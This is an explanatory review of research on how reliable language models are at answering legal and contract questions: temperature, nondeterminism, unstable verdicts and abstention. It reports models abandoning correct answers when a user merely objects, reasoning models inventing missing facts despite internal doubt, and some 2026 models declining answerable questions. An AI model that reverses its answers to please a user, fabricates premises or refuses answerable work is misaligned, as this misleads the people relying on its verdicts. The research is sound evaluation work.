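*Temperature-Induced Uncertainty in Fixed-Context Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an Old Dominion University study, separated the effect of temperature from that of the search step by giving the model the same retrieved passages each time it answered a given question. The model answered each of nine questions about machine learning 30 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, for 1,350 responses in total. The answers varied more as the temperature rose, especially for the hard questions, but the average score was 0.9959 out of 1 for correctness and 0.9981 for support in the passages.

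This is good evidence that answers can vary without becoming wrong, since there are many correct ways to explain the same passage. It is much weaker evidence about contracts, because the test used only nine textbook questions, and a model may know the answers without reading the passages. Another language model did the scoring, and the scores were so close to the maximum that the questions were probably too easy to show much difference between temperatures.

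*HalluHard* (2026) is a much harder test, in which models answer a series of questions in a conversation and cite sources for their claims. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to zero made almost no difference, even though the high hallucination rates left plenty of room for improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 59.6% at 1.0 and 60.0% at zero, while GLM-4.7, with reasoning switched on, had 77.5% at 1.0 and 77.1% at zero. On the legal questions alone, Claude's rate was slightly higher at 1.0 (46.1%) than at zero (44.8%), and GLM's was lowest at 0.6. These questions test what a model can recall or cite rather than how it reads a contract.

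*Grounded Optimization* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-nano on rewriting personal documents, with and without a set of safeguards. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1.0, the number of detected errors fell from 62 to 45 without the safeguards and rose from 3 to 6 with them. The researchers are cautious about the first trend because the number of errors varied so much between documents, and the second is a difference of only three errors.

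Two studies found clearer benefits from lower temperatures. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the success rate of one small model, ministral-3, on engineering tasks fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at 1.0. Other models also tended to do worse at higher temperatures when they didn't use reasoning, although two Gemma 4 models were essentially unaffected. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

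The two studies suggest that temperature can matter, although neither task involved answering questions from a supplied document. The effect probably depends on the model and the length of the answer, and the most striking losses here come from small models. It is reasonable to try a lower temperature with such a model, as long as the test includes questions about missing clauses as well as questions the contract answers.

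Consistency between runs is a separate reason to choose a low temperature. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), a study of text classification, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy score, from 0.657 to 0.650. But on the same task, Mistral Large's consistency between repeated runs fell from 0.973 to 0.828, and on a second task from 0.911 to 0.611. Some variation between runs remains even at a temperature of zero.

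### Above 1

At temperatures above 1, a model may stop producing usable text. Renze and Guven found that GPT-3.5's accuracy began to fall quickly after 1.0 and reached zero at about 1.6. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at about 1.6 and above, some responses, especially from older models, began normally and then drifted into strange symbols, fragments of other languages or nonsense.

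La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open-weight models on school mathematics problems and difficult multiple-choice questions. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 17 to 38 percentage points in six of the models when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and by at most 10 points in the other seven. In the six fragile models, the share of replies that ran out of space or gave no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the share that reached a wrong answer did not rise.

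So most of this lost accuracy came from incoherent or unfinished replies, not from plausible mistakes. A firm can check for this problem without an answer key by seeing whether the share of unfinished replies jumps as the temperature rises. La Rosa found that discarding the least probable tokens before each draw, which many programs can do, recovered most of the loss. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the range most systems use, only Llama-3.1-8B lost noticeable accuracy.

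The study used only 50 questions from each test and small models of up to 12 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off. In a check of one model with reasoning switched on, accuracy fell by 10 points, but the check used just 25 questions. The results are therefore a reason for caution about high temperatures in small models, but they provide little evidence about the leading reasoning models.

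### Whether users can change the setting

Users of some models cannot follow the advice to set the temperature to zero. *HalluHard* ran most models at zero but left the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models at their default because OpenAI did not let users change it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 could be set to either 0 or 1.

Google allows lower temperatures for Gemini 3 but, in guidance quoted in *HalluHard*, strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0. It warns that a lower temperature may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The looping is consistent with what Roig saw in open-weight models.

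Default temperatures also differ. When La Rosa checked in July 2026, the reference pages for OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming interfaces listed a default of 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B came with a default of 0.6, and Mistral suggested 0.15 for some of its models. Some models may not accept values other than the default, even if the general reference page lists a default, so a firm has to check the documentation for the exact model it uses.

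### Instructions compared with temperature

Users can change a model's instructions even when they can't change its temperature, and two studies suggest that instructions matter more. *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) compared the two on general-knowledge questions that invite common misconceptions. Instructions significantly affected the accuracy of all three models, while temperature had a comparatively minor effect. Giving the models worked examples produced the best average score for word overlap with the reference answers. Telling them to say "I don't know" brought answers closer in meaning to the reference but made them less precise. The models were small, and even the best average overlap score was only 0.1889 out of 1. Word overlap is also a poor measure of truth, because a correct answer can use different words from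 the reference.

The medical study *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the question about the missing discount. The researchers gave six models 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist, and counted how often the models accepted the detail and elaborated on it. Setting the temperature to zero didn't significantly lower this rate, but a prompt designed to reduce hallucination cut the average from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%.

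## Does the same model reach the same verdict when asked again or in other words?

On hard legal questions, a model often changes its verdict between identical runs, even at a temperature of zero. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three leading models 500 such questions, each twenty times in the same words. Claude 3.5 gave both possible verdicts on about one question in ten, GPT-4o on more than four in ten and Gemini 1.5 on half. The developers have since replaced all three models, and the evidence about newer ones is thinner. Rewording the question or merely objecting to the verdict can also change it.

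### Twenty identical requests

The questions came from appeals on which the judges had split. The researchers left out very short cases because they tend to be decided on procedure, very long ones because they are hard to summarise, and any that depended on a single state's law. OpenAI's o1 model reduced each remaining case to five paragraphs, three with the facts and one with the best arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data. The average question was 665 words long, so the models did not have to search a long file.

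Each model wrote out its reasoning and then, in reply to a follow-up request, named the party that should win. The researchers set the temperature to zero and fixed every other available setting that might add randomness.

The researchers measured a model's stability on a question as the share of runs that returned the most common verdict. They called the model unstable if that share was below 100%, so one different verdict in twenty runs was enough.

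| Model | Questions with both verdicts | Runs that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.89% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.44% |

In the middle column, a 19 to 1 split counts the same as a 10 to 10 split, so the column does not give the chance that a second run will contradict the first. If all of GPT-4o's unstable questions had split 19 to 1, two runs picked at random would have disagreed on about 4% of the 500 questions. If they had all split 10 to 10, the figure would have been about 23%. The real figure is somewhere in between, pulled towards the lower end because GPT-4o had disproportionately many questions with a stability just under 100%. Gemini also had such a cluster, but Claude 3.5 did not.

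Questions that drew unstable answers from one model often drew stable answers from the others. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected if their instability had been unrelated. But the correlations between their stability scores were low, from 0.123 to 0.181, so a firm can't identify the risky questions by testing a different model. Question length didn't help much either, because only Gemini became less stable on longer questions, and the effect was small.

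The researchers also tested o1, a reasoning model, on 50 of the questions. It gave both verdicts on 14 of them, or 28%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. o1 was apparently steadier than GPT-4o at a temperature of zero, even though OpenAI had fixed o1's temperature at 1.0. If the two models were equally unstable, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning may make conclusions more consistent, but they could not test this on a closed model.

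### Agreement with the court

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme expected a good model to side with the court slightly more than half the time, because the winning party probably had somewhat better arguments and the decision itself then moved the law in that party's direction. They report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did better than chance and Gemini 1.5 did worse, and that all three results were statistically significant.

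None of the three scores is clearly different from chance. The published margin of error, 0.98 percentage points, is correct only if each model's 10,000 verdicts are independent. But those verdicts cover only 500 cases, and the twenty verdicts on each case are mostly the same. Counting cases instead of verdicts widens the margin to roughly four points.

The models agreed with one another much more often than with the courts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 reached the same verdict 79% of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 72%, and Claude and Gemini 70%. Coin tosses would have matched half the time. The researchers offer two explanations for why the models leaned the same way on many cases. The judges had the full record, but the models had summaries, which may have favoured one side even though o1 was instructed to present both equally well. Alternatively, similar training may lead the models to similar answers.

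### What twenty runs can miss

A model can give twenty identical verdicts and still be unstable. Suppose a model finds for the supplier in 95% of runs and for the buyer in 5%. All twenty runs will favour the supplier 36% of the time (0.95^20), so the test detects the instability only 64% of the time. If the model finds for the buyer in 1% of runs, the test detects the instability 18% of the time. The table's instability rates are therefore minimums, and Claude 3.5 might have given both verdicts on more than 53 questions if it had been run more times.

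If 5% of a model's verdicts dissent from the rest, a tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dissent. Twenty identical verdicts are still compatible with a dissent rate as high as about 14%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for sorting routine correspondence, but it offers little reassurance to a supplier whose business depends on one verdict.

A small dissent rate also matters more when there are more cases. If a court or company used such a model once for each of 1,000 disputes, and the dissent rate was 5% in every one, about 50 disputes would get the opposite of the verdict the model usually gives for that dispute.

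### Newer models

A study described in a National Law Review article comes closest to a repeat on newer models. It also used identical legal prompts, and the models still reached different conclusions. On complex tasks, the most consistent model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4, was consistent only 57% of the time. On simple tasks, the most consistent was Opus 4, which departed from its usual conclusion in about one attempt in fifteen. Answers to multiple-choice questions in the style of a bar exam were almost perfectly consistent.

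The 57% isn't comparable to the stability figures for Claude 3.5, because this study required the reasoning to match as well as the outcome. Two runs that both found for the supplier, one because the supplier replaced its subcontractor quickly and the other because air freight was too expensive, would presumably have counted as inconsistent. Anthropic has also replaced both models since. The contrast between complex and simple tasks is probably the more durable finding, and it fits the supply contract, where a model is far more likely to change its answer about reasonable efforts than about the delivery date.

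A steady average can hide changes in individual results. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5 on a software task with 43 requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases stayed the same for only 33 of the requirements. A company that monitored only the overall score would not have noticed the changes in the other ten, though someone who relied on one of those requirements might have.

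### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most probable token, so identical inputs should produce identical texts. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested this on five models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with ten runs of each. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs. Given worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on only half of the college mathematics questions, and it did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any of them.

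Some of that variation may come from the program the researchers used to extract the answers, which relied on many hard-coded rules and could misread an unusual format. They also found that models were less stable when their replies were longer. This is relevant to legal verdicts, which usually come at the end of a long analysis.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but a model performs billions of operations for each token.

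Rounding makes two runs differ only if the machine adds numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the change in order mainly to batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its additions. Since the batch grows and shrinks with demand, the rounding in one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Another common explanation is that the many processors inside a graphics chip may finish their work in a different order each time, but when the lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, it got exactly the same result every time.

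These differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Suppose a model analyzing the supply contract has written "The supplier's response was". It gives "prompt" a probability of 0.3001 and "slow" 0.2999. A rounding difference can reverse their order. The program then writes "slow", and the rest of the analysis builds on that word. A long analysis has many such near-ties, so it has many chances to diverge from one run to the next.

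Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3 235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The full replies included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. Both birthplaces are correct, but the same mechanism can lead a model to decide for the buyer in one run and for the supplier in another.

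Llama-3-8B's results did not vary when Atil and colleagues ran it on their own machines without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, which is consistent with this explanation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that results from commercial services may also vary because successive requests may go to machines with slightly different hardware.

### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of the additions no longer depends on the size of the batch. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. But a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 with the new version, or 42 after one improvement. The lab had made little effort to optimise its code, so these figures are probably close to the worst case. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how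 the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, built on this method.

A different remedy is to keep more digits. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, propose storing a model's numbers in a 16-bit format, which saves memory, but doing all the calculations in 32 bits. This makes the rounding errors smaller, so they should change the outcome of fewer near-ties.

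A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can use both remedies, while customers of a closed model can use only what the developer offers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also point out that developers keep changing closed models out of public view, so a verdict from March may not be reproducible in June, however the rounding is handled.

Repeatable answers are valuable when someone has to audit a decision, but they don't make a close case any clearer. If the supplier's case was close, a repeatable model will give the same verdict every time it is asked the same question, and nobody will see the 14 to 6 split that would have shown how close it was. A small change in the question may still reverse the verdict.

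### Asking in other words

Much of the research on wording concerns "ordinary meaning", the way an average English speaker would understand a legal text, which American judges often rely on. Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over whether the word covers installing a trampoline in a garden. He reasoned that the models had been trained on an enormous amount of everyday English.

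In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Jonathan Choi took five legal scenarios that Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had used to argue for model-assisted interpretation, and generated 2,000 paraphrases of each. He concluded that the models' judgements depended heavily on the phrasing of the prompt, the choice of model and the method of turning its output into an answer. With so many paraphrases, a few clumsy ones can't explain the result. But five scenarios are too few to show how common the problem is across legal questions.

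*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used many more scenarios and far fewer wordings. The researchers asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 short insurance disputes. They worded each question in nine ways, without changing the facts or the policy. For every model and scenario, they identified the majority verdict across the nine wordings, then counted how often each wording went against it.

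| Form of the question | Share of cases in which it gave the minority verdict |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
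| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

The model gave the same verdict every time in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Some of the wordings are hard for people too, and the researchers acknowledge this about the double negative. But even after they removed the four most troublesome wordings, the models were consistent on only a third of the scenarios.

The figure of nine in 2,070 makes the best model look less consistent than it was. Most of the 15 models were small, and some barely responded to the facts. Three gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. A model that answered "yes" or "A" to everything would split 5 to 4 on every scenario, because "yes" means "covered" in some forms and "not covered" in others. One of the smallest Llama models split 5 to 4 on 129 of the 138. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study,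 gave the same verdict in every form on only five scenarios, but on 63 others only one form produced a different verdict, and on 57 only two did. On average, 82% of its answers on a scenario matched its majority verdict.

Repeated runs would not expose the models that ignored the facts. The instruction-tuned Llama 8B answered the plain question with "not covered" every time, so it might score 100% on stability. Norman and colleagues make a related objection to the simple agreement rates that developers use to validate model judges. These rates don't correct for chance matches, so they overstate how well a model tells one case from another.

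Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with people, using about 30 human judgements per scenario. GPT-4 did best. Its probabilities predicted the human majority on 83% of the scenarios when the cut-off was chosen in hindsight, while always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. But GPT-4 was sometimes far off. In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

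### The order of the parties

A model's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the options. In the table above, swapping options A and B without changing their content reduced how often the form went against the majority from 39% to 24%. Norman and colleagues also found order effects in some of the model judges they tested. Padolsey's essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, lists order effects and sensitivity to the prompt as problems for models that make decisions in areas such as hiring, health and law.

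Blair-Stanek and Van Durme kept the text of each question identical, including the order of the arguments, so their instability rates don't include any effect of order. A tester can measure that effect in the supply dispute by running the file twenty times with the buyer's letter first and twenty times with the supplier's letter first. If the buyer wins 14 runs in one order and 6 in the other, the verdict depends heavily on which letter comes first.

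Two single runs of a model could differ by chance, so comparing verdicts requires repeated runs. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) offers a benchmark for measuring how stable a model's verdicts are when the prompt is paraphrased without changing its meaning. Unless testers also repeat each prompt word for word, they could mistake chance variation for sensitivity to wording.

### How far the wording results reach

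Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that the experiments in favour of using models to interpret legal texts are "brittle and frequently arbitrary". The experiments on the other side have limits too. Apart from GPT-4, the models Purushothama and colleagues chose had little or no training beyond the initial stage, because the aim was to test Newsom's idea that training on vast amounts of text is enough. That choice was sensible for the test, but it makes the results a poor guide to how a current assistant will behave after much more training.

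They also took each verdict from the probabilities of the first token, so the models could not reason before answering. A model that can write out its reasoning may work out that disagreeing with "John is not covered" means that he is covered. But a longer reply also gives rounding errors more chances to change the verdict, so reasoning could help a model with awkward wordings and still leave it unstable on close cases.

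Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to prompts in earlier studies came from scoring methods that read token probabilities or required exact wording. When another model judged the replies by their meaning, the scores varied much less between prompts. Purushothama and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They compared their first-token method with a manual reading of the models' replies and judged the first-token method more robust. An average score can also stay stable across wordings while individual verdicts change, as with GPT-5's test cases.

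Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, cite Choi's criticism but report different results. They removed a term from real contracts, had models predict it from the rest, and found that "differently trained models, variously prompted, kept returning the same answer". Their task had a recoverable answer, though, because the parties had written the term, whereas Choi's scenarios came from disputes over meaning. Models may well be robust when predicting a missing term but fragile when interpreting a disputed one, just as they are more consistent on simple legal tasks than on complex ones.

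Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accept Choi's criticism and offer their own product, a classifier called Arbitrus. They say it gave perfectly consistent results in a small version of his test. This claim comes from the product's developers, and the classifier's verdicts could be consistent but still wrong.

When a verdict depends on wording, whoever writes the question has an advantage. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want. Suppose 30% of reasonable wordings produce a verdict for the supplier. If the supplier's lawyer tries five unrelated wordings, the chance of getting at least one favourable verdict is 83%. A judge who sees only that verdict cannot know about the other four. The parties could prevent this by agreeing on the exact question before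 either runs it.

### When the user objects

A verdict can also change after the model has given it. In *Ask Again, Then Fail*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked models questions with known answers and challenged each correct response. They asked "Are you sure?", said they disagreed and told the model to think again, or proposed a wrong answer and asked what the model thought.

The version of ChatGPT the researchers tested often abandoned correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" On a set of true-or-false questions at temperature zero, it first answered 62% correctly, but it stood by the correct answer on only 19% after the follow-up. It gave up about 70% of its right answers, even though the follow-up contained no argument against them. At a temperature of 1.0, the proportion was almost the same. On the same questions, Google's PaLM 2 abandoned 6% of its right answers at a temperature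 of 0.4 and 61% at zero. The researchers found no clear pattern across models and tasks.

These models date from 2023, so their percentages don't show how a current model would behave. Even then, training Vicuna, a small open-weight model, to keep its correct answers reduced the rate at which it abandoned them by an average of 32%. The researchers challenged only correct answers, so the figures show the harm a challenge can do but leave out the wrong answers it might have corrected.

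When a model judges a dispute between a buyer and a supplier, it should reconsider if the supplier points to a letter it overlooked, but it should not change its verdict just because the supplier's lawyer types "I don't agree". Otherwise the verdict will go to whoever objects last. A firm can test a current model for this by objecting without reasons to a set of its verdicts, some for buyers and some for suppliers, and counting the reversals. Some of those reversals would have happened anyway, so the firm should also ask the model to restate its verdict in an equal number of conversations without any objection, and compare the counts.

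## What happens when the document is silent, ambiguous or unfamiliar?

Language models often answer questions their documents do not settle. In one test, five models from 2024 gave wrong answers to 15% to 40% of such questions. Some models from 2026 nearly always abstain when the evidence is missing, but several of them also decline questions they could have answered. There is little evidence that unfamiliar topics cause errors by themselves.

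### Four hard questions about the supply contract

Suppose one clause of the supply contract requires the buyer to report defects "within 30 days of the delivery date", and another defines a month as 28 days. Someone asks a model four questions.

| Question | Difficulty | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| How much would air freight have cost? | The letters mention air freight but give no price. | The file does not give the price. |
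| What is the last day for reporting defects? | "Delivery date" could mean the agreed date, 3 March, or the day the goods arrived, 24 March. | 2 April on one reading and 23 April on the other. |
| What discount does the buyer get for late delivery? | The question assumes a discount that does not exist. | The contract has no such discount. |
| If the buyer has two months to pay from 24 March, when does that period end? | The contract's month is shorter than the one the model learned in training. | 19 May, because of the definition. With ordinary months it would be 24 May. |

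The answer about the discount is correct only if the model has the whole contract. A model given a few retrieved passages should answer only that those passages don't mention a discount.

### When the answer is missing

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, distinguished failing to read a text from failing to notice that it doesn't contain the answer. They call a text sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. A text on the right subject is still insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. A reader can apply the label without knowing the true answer, so a sufficient text can still be wrong.

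The researchers labelled 115 questions and their passages by hand, finding the passages sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. They made the set difficult by including insufficient passages that were closely related to the question and often contained a name from it.

| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient text | Wrong answers, insufficient text | Abstentions, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
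| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |

Claude gave two wrong answers when the text was sufficient and 19 when it wasn't. The insufficient group had only 52 questions, so the highest rates have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and the order of the top three is unreliable.

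Models also answered some questions correctly when the text was insufficient, as GPT-4o did for 23.1% of such questions. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to facts the models had learned in training, and others to lucky guesses, for instance on yes-or-no questions. A model can't learn the price of air freight in a private dispute from its training, so it would probably get some similar questions wrong in a contract review.

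### Whether related text helps

Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no passages and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. They suggest that any supplied text makes a model more confident. But the 10.2% covers all the questions, while the 66.1% covers only those with insufficient passages, and those questions may have been harder. The effect of adding text could therefore be smaller than the gap between the two figures.

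In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found that retrieved passages had the opposite effect, making models more likely to admit that they lacked an answer. They asked 27 models 300 questions about things added to the documentation of the video game Minecraft after March 2025, and let the models search an older copy. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives; the older pages described leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, but not copper. The models admitted that they lacked the answer on an average of 17.1% of the questions without documents, and on 56.4% with five retrieved passages.

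The two results may differ because the models behaved differently without passages. Gemma gave few wrong answers, so its error rate could rise a lot, while the models in the Minecraft test rarely abstained. The missing information may also be easier to notice in a list of every armour except copper.

More searching undid some of the improvement. When Thakur and colleagues let the models ask for up to two further rounds of passages, the abstention rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it found a passage about the Magma Cube and answered from that. A model that keeps searching the supply contract for a late-delivery discount could similarly find a discount for early payment and report that instead.

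How a product handles weak search results also matters. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares CustomGPT.ai, which mostly declined to answer when its search returned nothing, with Google's Gemini file search, which declined only four of 3,000 questions. Retrieved text accompanied 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and 100% of Gemini's. We can infer little from Gemini's figure about what caused its errors, because Gemini attached text to almost every request, but both figures show that a citation doesn't prove the cited passage answers the question.

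### Reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. Some of these lacked necessary facts, while others were ambiguous, rested on a false premise or had no known answer. The best of the 20 models tested, Qwen 2.5 32B, abstained on an average of 71% of the questions where it should have. Larger Llama models did little better than smaller ones.

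Two of the tested models were versions of other models in the test that had been given extra training in reasoning. Both were more accurate than the originals on answerable questions but worse at abstaining.

| Original model | Reasoning version | Correct abstentions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | s1.1 | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

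The paper describes this as an average drop of 24%, but the scores fell by an average of 24 percentage points. In relative terms, the two models lost 30% and 39% of their correct abstentions.

Kirichenko and colleagues also deleted the facts from mathematics problems and left only the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. Doubt appeared more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which models showed internal signs of recognising that a problem was unsolvable but still answered it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers in training teaches models to always give an answer.

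Since each pair of models has the same origin, this is good evidence that reasoning training can reduce abstention, but it doesn't show that such training always will. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained correctly 66% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 69%. Different training might also prevent the problem, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that rewarding efficient reasoning does.

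### Models from 2026

Newer models differ widely, and some now abstain too much. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right answer among the options and then with a wrong one in its place. The models should have abstained far more often when the right answer was missing, but the average increase was only 5.05 percentage points. Only Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had statistically significant increases, of about 11 points each.

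When the right answer was available, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of the questions and Astra on 63.0%. Sol's abstention rate rose less than Claude's on the altered questions, so it must have chosen a wrong option on roughly nine in ten of them or more. Neither model's behavior is much use to someone who wants to know whether a document contains the answer.

*EarthRecord* (2026) gives a more encouraging result, although it tests models on satellite images instead of documents. It includes 12 questions that the available evidence could not settle, and each model tried them three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of these 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35, but in only 4.2% of runs on recognition questions that had an answer. So, at least on this small test, a model can abstain reliably when the evidence is insufficient and still rarely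 abstain when there is an answer.

GPT-6.1 Terra abstained in all 36 runs, but also in 42.9% of the runs on answerable recognition questions. It usually stopped after about three steps without viewing an image. It declined 28 of the answerable questions on all three attempts, although Opus 5.5 answered 15 of those 28 correctly every time. A model that reports no clause about defects in the supply contract may therefore have stopped searching too early.

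Developers and users can make a model abstain more, but sometimes it then also declines questions it could answer. Kirichenko and colleagues improved abstention with a general instruction that described when to abstain, and unnecessary abstentions did not rise much. Training a model to abstain had a larger drawback in the Minecraft test. Trust-Align 3B, which was trained this way, abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

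Training a model to abstain can also fail. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know". On one set of questions, the trained model abstained at most about 2% of the time, down from 11.8% before training.

### When there are two readings

Min and colleagues introduced the best-known test of ambiguous questions, AmbigQA, in 2020. They found that more than half the questions in an existing collection had several plausible answers. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on the film version. AmbigQA pairs such questions with more specific ones, so a tester can see which readings an answer covers.

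*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when given only the question, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant passages made the models ask for clarification less often.

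The researchers conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it in their answers. The models may recognise it less well than that suggests, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would identify all the ambiguous ones. The task also called for an answer, which may have made the models less likely to ask for clarification. All ten models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

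A model can also miss an ambiguity because it has access to only one reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of a question that fits two films when the model has information about only one. The same could happen with the supply contract if a search step returned the clause with the agreed delivery date but not the delivery note with the actual date. The model would then have no evidence that the deadline for reporting defects could be 23 April.

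In the dialogues that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines, people rarely asked directly about an ambiguous phrase, while a model sometimes did. The people could often clear up a misunderstanding later in the conversation, but a buyer who relies on the wrong deadline may not get that chance.

A clarifying question helps when the user knows what they meant, but it helps less when the contract itself is ambiguous, because the user may not know which date the parties intended. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list each interpretation with its own answer, and these models covered more of the valid answers than the alternatives tested. For the defects clause, that would mean giving both 2 April and 23 April. The training also penalised the models for inventing extra readings of clear requests, which matters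 because a reviewer would soon ignore a model that kept flagging clear clauses as ambiguous.

### When the question assumes something false

A false premise is easier to notice when it contradicts common knowledge. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models easily handle the simple false-premise questions that misled earlier ones, so testers need subtler examples. The late-delivery discount is subtle because many contracts could contain such a discount, and a model can only tell that this one doesn't by reading it.

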